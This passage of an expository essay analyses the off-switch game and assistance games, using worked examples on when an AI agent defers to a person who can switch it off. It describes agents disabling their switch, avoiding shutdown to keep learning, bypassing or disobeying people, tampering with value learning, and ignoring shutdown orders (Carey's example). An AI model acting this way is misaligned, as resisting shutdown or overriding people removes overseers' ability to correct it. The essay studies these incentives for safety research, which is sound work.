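- carry out the plan without asking, for example by disabling its switch first
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off

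A rational person allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ on average. A robot that decides alone gets $E[U]$ or 0, whichever is higher. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for its owner. It thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, she says yes 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, a gain of 8 over booking without asking. If the range is −10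 to 90 instead, the assistant is already 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

The gain also depends on why the switch gets pressed. If lightning turned the robot off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. A robot that already knows $U$ gains nothing from asking even a perfectly rational person, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better to decide alone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also conclude that an agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about a person's utility.

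### What happens to the gain as the agent learns

Suppose the robot receives some information $I$ before it decides. On average, this doesn't change what a fully informed person's decision is worth. But the robot's own best choice improves or stays the same on average:

$$E\big[\max(E[U\mid I],0)\big]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],0)$$

Learning can't make the robot's own decisions worse on average, because the robot can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. (This is a case of a theorem on the value of information that I. J. Good published in 1967.) The gain from deferring is how much better the person's decision is than the robot's, so it can't rise on average as the robot learns.

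Suppose an assistant is thinking of booking a boat trip. The trip is worth +10 to the owner if the lake is calm and the owner likes boats, and −10 otherwise. The assistant gives the lake a 0.5 chance of being calm and the owner a 0.8 chance of liking boats, and treats the two as independent. The owner can see the lake from the window.

The trip is a good idea with probability 0.4, so booking it without asking is worth 4 − 6, or −2. An assistant that decided alone would therefore do nothing, which is worth 0. If it asks, the owner says yes only when the trip is a good idea, so deferring is worth 4 more than deciding alone.

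Now suppose the assistant reads a reliable weather report. If the lake is rough, the trip is a bad idea whatever the owner likes, and asking gains nothing. If the lake is calm, booking without asking is worth 6 and asking is worth 8, a gain of 2. The average gain from asking is now 1, which comes from the owner's knowledge of their own taste. The other 3 units of the gain before the report came from the owner's view of the lake, which the assistant no longer needs.

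The report didn't change the assistant's estimate of the owner's taste, because the assistant considered taste and the lake's condition independent. Past behavior can link them, as it did at the fork in the road. Suppose the assistant saw the owner rent a boat yesterday but couldn't see the lake, which was in the same condition as today. On rough water people go out only on errands, whether or not they like boats, so the rental is no evidence of taste. On calm water, people who like boats rent them about ten times as often as people who don't. If the assistant first put the chance that the owner likes boats at 0.65, it should now put it at 0.95 if the lake is calm and leave it at 0.65 if the lake is rough. If the assistant considers calm and rough water equally likely after seeing the rental, the overall chance that the owner likes boats is 0.8, as before.

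The gain from deferring now starts at 4.75 and falls to an average of 0.25 after the weather report. The report isn't about the owner, but news of calm water cuts the chance that the owner dislikes boats from 20 percent to 5 percent. News of rough water raises that chance to 35 percent, but then the trip is a bad idea whether or not the owner likes boats.

| What the assistant saw yesterday | Likes boats, if calm | Likes boats, if rough | Gain before the report | Gain if calm | Gain if rough | Average gain after |
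|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| the owner rented a boat | 0.95 | 0.65 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| the owner stayed ashore | 0.65 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.75 |

The last row shows that a link between the world and values can also preserve uncertainty. Everyone stays ashore when the water is rough, but when it is calm, most of those who stay ashore dislike boats. A report of calm water therefore makes the assistant less sure that the owner likes boats. The gain from asking then rises slightly, to 3.5, although on average it still falls.

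An assistant that keeps watching its owner will also learn the owner's taste. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives a robot a series of orders, choosing among ten actions by softmax. The robot infers from these orders what the person cares about, then does what it thinks the person would most want, even if that means disobeying. As the robot learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Because it corrected the person's mistakes, the person did better with this robot than with one that always obeyed, which can do no better than the person giving the orders.

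### When the agent and the person know different things

The boat owner knew everything that the assistant knew, but people worry most about losing control of AI systems that know things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to such cases. An agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Garber and colleagues show that an agent doesn't always defer less as it moves from the first situation to the second.

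In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. An assistant has a piece of code that is written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Computer | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
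|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. This policy is worth 1 overall. The best policy is for the assistant to ask only about the new code and run the old code without asking, since the old code at worst fails harmlessly. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is new. This policy is worth 1.75, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

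In a variant with three versions, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, because the person's extra knowledge allows a better division of decisions that involves less asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent can defer less when it has less information, so keeping an agent ignorant of the world is not a reliable way to make it defer. They leave open how common such cases are in practice.

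### Fully updated deference

In the original off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide alone.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, makes this option the center of an argument against relying on uncertainty. Suppose an agent considers three accounts of what people value equally likely. If it pursues the right one, the result is worth 90, and if it pursues a wrong one, 0. If people switch it off and carry on without it, they achieve 60. Guessing is worth only 30 on average, so the agent would rather let them switch it off. But it could also keep running, watch people until it knows which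 account is right, and then pursue that one. This is worth 90 minus the cost of the delay, so it beats the 60 from shutdown unless the delay costs more than 30. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the essay.)

An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown before it has learned anything. The essay discusses two ways to prevent the agent from learning and describes a problem with each.

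One is to have the agent believe that people's behavior doesn't reveal which account is right. But the agent had a reason to accept shutdown only because it expected people to act fairly well according to their true values, and if they do, their behavior should reveal something about those values. If people would act the same way under all three accounts and do fairly well under each, the agent can probably find something that does even better under all three.

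The other is to give the agent uncertainty that no observation could resolve. Such an agent has nothing to learn from people, so it acts on the average of the possibilities, as if that average were a fixed goal. If it can't tell whether paperclips or staples are valuable, it may fill half the universe with each.

Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that learning is harmful only if the agent learns the wrong thing. If the agent gave the true values some probability at the start and updated correctly on what it saw, it is probably right when it concludes that people would be worse off without it, and people who knew what it knew might well agree. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot's growing disobedience benefited the person.

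The critics answer that people want an off switch in case the agent has learned the wrong thing. According to the essay, if we knew how to write a starting point from which an agent would reliably learn our true values, we would already have solved most of the problem. A switch that works only in that case adds little protection. I think this answer refutes the idea that uncertainty can replace a reliable way of learning values, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that uncertainty gives an agent good reasons to ask while it is still learning.

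The argument also depends on how much better the agent is than people at achieving what they want. In the boat example, the owner can only approve or reject the trip, and asking gets the full value of 4. An assistant that investigated both the lake and the owner's taste would get 4 minus any value lost by investigating, so asking is at least as good if the owner doesn't make mistakes. In the essay's scenario, people who switch the agent off also lose its help.

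The off-switch game is a simple *assistance game*, in which a person knows the goal and an agent has to infer it while helping. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that deep reinforcement learning can solve much more complex assistance games, which researchers had largely dismissed as too hard. The agent's success depends on what the person wants rather than on their ratings, so unlike the robot that stuffed the wardrobe, it has no incentive to deceive them for a better rating. But training such an agent requires a model of how people respond to it, and that model again relies on assumptions about the planner.

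### Whether the agent will learn honestly

Accurate beliefs about the world usually help an agent, whatever it wants. Armstrong's post *Learning values versus learning knowledge* argues that an agent's beliefs about its own goal are different. An AI system that talks with people will probably learn what they mean by "chocolate bar" quite well. But if it has to make chocolate bars and also work out what counts as one, a looser definition makes its task easier. It may keep an accurate concept for predicting people and a more convenient one for measuring its own success. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues more generally that an agent that learns values is choosing the values it will later have, so its present values can give it a reason to interfere with the learning.

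A commenter on the post objected that nobody has to build a system whose goals are disconnected from what it knows. Armstrong replied that connecting the two isn't enough, because designers still have to make sure the terms in the goal come to mean what people intend.

Assistance games partly avoid this problem by treating $U$ as a fact about the person. An assistant that convinced itself the owner likes boats wouldn't make the trip any better, and would know this in advance. It could still gain by making the owner's tastes easier to satisfy. Neth points out that an agent might do this even if it always let people switch it off.

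### If values stay unidentifiable

If learning values weakens deference, the uncertainty implied by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem may preserve some of it. An agent that can't tell whether a person chooses well or always chooses the opposite of what they want will stay unsure of what the person wants, however long it watches.

But pressing a switch is also behavior, and the agent has to interpret it. A person who chooses well allows the plan when $U$ is positive, which is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. A perverse person allows it when $U$ is negative, which is worth $E[\min(U,0)]$. If the two are equally likely and the agent can't tell which it is dealing with, deferring is worth

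$$\tfrac12E[\max(U,0)]+\tfrac12E[\min(U,0)]=\tfrac12E[U]$$

Deferring is never worth more than what the agent can get by deciding alone. If $E[U]$ is positive, carrying out the plan is worth twice as much as deferring, and if it is negative, switching off is worth more than deferring. For the boat trip, before the assistant has seen or read anything, deferring is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant will remain uncertain about the owner's values, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to ask.

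Suppose instead that the owner chooses well with probability $q$. Deferring is then worth $4q-6(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.6. This threshold rises to 0.8 once the assistant knows that the lake is calm, and to 0.95 if it also saw the owner rent a boat. A good trip gains as much as a bad one loses, so the assistant should defer exactly when it trusts the owner's decision more than its own. As it learns, it has to trust the owner more to keep deferring. If we assume only that people choose better than at random, we know only that $q$ is above 0.5, which isn't enough in any of these cases.

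Real people are noisy, not perverse. For a noisy person and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the plan, $\pi'$ measures how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from a person whose decisions respond to $U$. The second is what it would lose if the same number of interventions came at random. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks, but a noisy person will still sometimes overrule it by mistake, so the net gain from deferring eventually turns negative unless $\mu$ is zero. People sometimes want a robot that doesn't defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving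 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular kind of noise, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever it believes and however people err. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes each possible person by their tastes and how rational they are. The robot sees a set of the person's past choices before it decides whether to defer, so it must use those choices to judge both what the person wants and how far to trust them.

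Neth shows that a little doubt about people is enough to end deference. In the second hotel example, suppose there is a small chance $\epsilon$ that the owner's answer is the opposite of what she prefers, perhaps because the assistant misheard her. Asking her and following the answer is then worth $40.5-41\epsilon$, so once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better to book without asking. At 2 percent, it would still be willing to hear her answer, but it would book even if she said no. A "no" makes it 84 percent likely that she doesn't want the hotel, but on average she loses only 5 if she doesn't want it and gains 45 if she does.

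With reasonable starting beliefs, that may be the right decision. Neth worries that designers can't be sure an agent's beliefs are reasonable, and uncertainty was supposed to protect people from unreasonable ones. Proofs that an agent will always defer need strong assumptions, such as perfect access to what people prefer and certainty that the agent will update correctly. Real agents may not meet them.

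Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies has a stronger reason to defer but is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### Too sure of the wrong values

An agent can also become too confident to correct while it still considers the true goal possible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. It needs two more blocks, one from each of them. For one shape, the person's next block has to go on the side. The other shape needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block on the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted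 the first shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. If it gave the first shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person can do with that block will prevent this.

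The robot mistakenly interprets the person as if they were working alone. Someone who wanted the second shape and was trying to be understood would put the block on top, since that can't mean anything else. A robot that takes this into account will read a block on the side as a request for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this interpretation makes the goal clear after one action, whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control.

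If an agent has ruled out what people want, no method of interpreting their behavior will let it learn this. The Astral Codex Ten essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is supposed to pursue people's preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in their favorite color. The AI is unsure which color they prefer, so it has a reason to ask them about that, but not about whether they want paperclips.

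Milli and colleagues studied a milder version, in which the robot's model leaves out some of the things the person cares about. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner either always prefers more heat or always prefers less. The owner finds the room just right and tells the robot to leave the heating alone. Neither preference would make this the best action, so the robot disobeys. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and the person was sometimes worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models contained extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still learned what the person wanted, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

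They also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. With their simplest method of inference, a robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it keeps obeying. This protected people when features were missing and caused no lasting loss when none were.

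*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such a test can fail. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original form of the assistance game. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test, but then always carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

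In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot believes the bad outcome is worth +54. In 5 percent of all cases, the robot has the wrong sign and the risky action is really worth −50. The robot then takes that action and ignores the order to stop, because no answer from the person could make stopping look better to it. These cases alone lower the expected value by 2.5, and no strategy the person could follow makes the game worth playing.

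If the designers program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a robot that can avoid the place where the button works will do so if it expects to benefit. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works only as long as it can't gain even a little by avoiding the button.

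Carey therefore proposes a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that keeps working even if the robot's beliefs about values are wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module intact. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.
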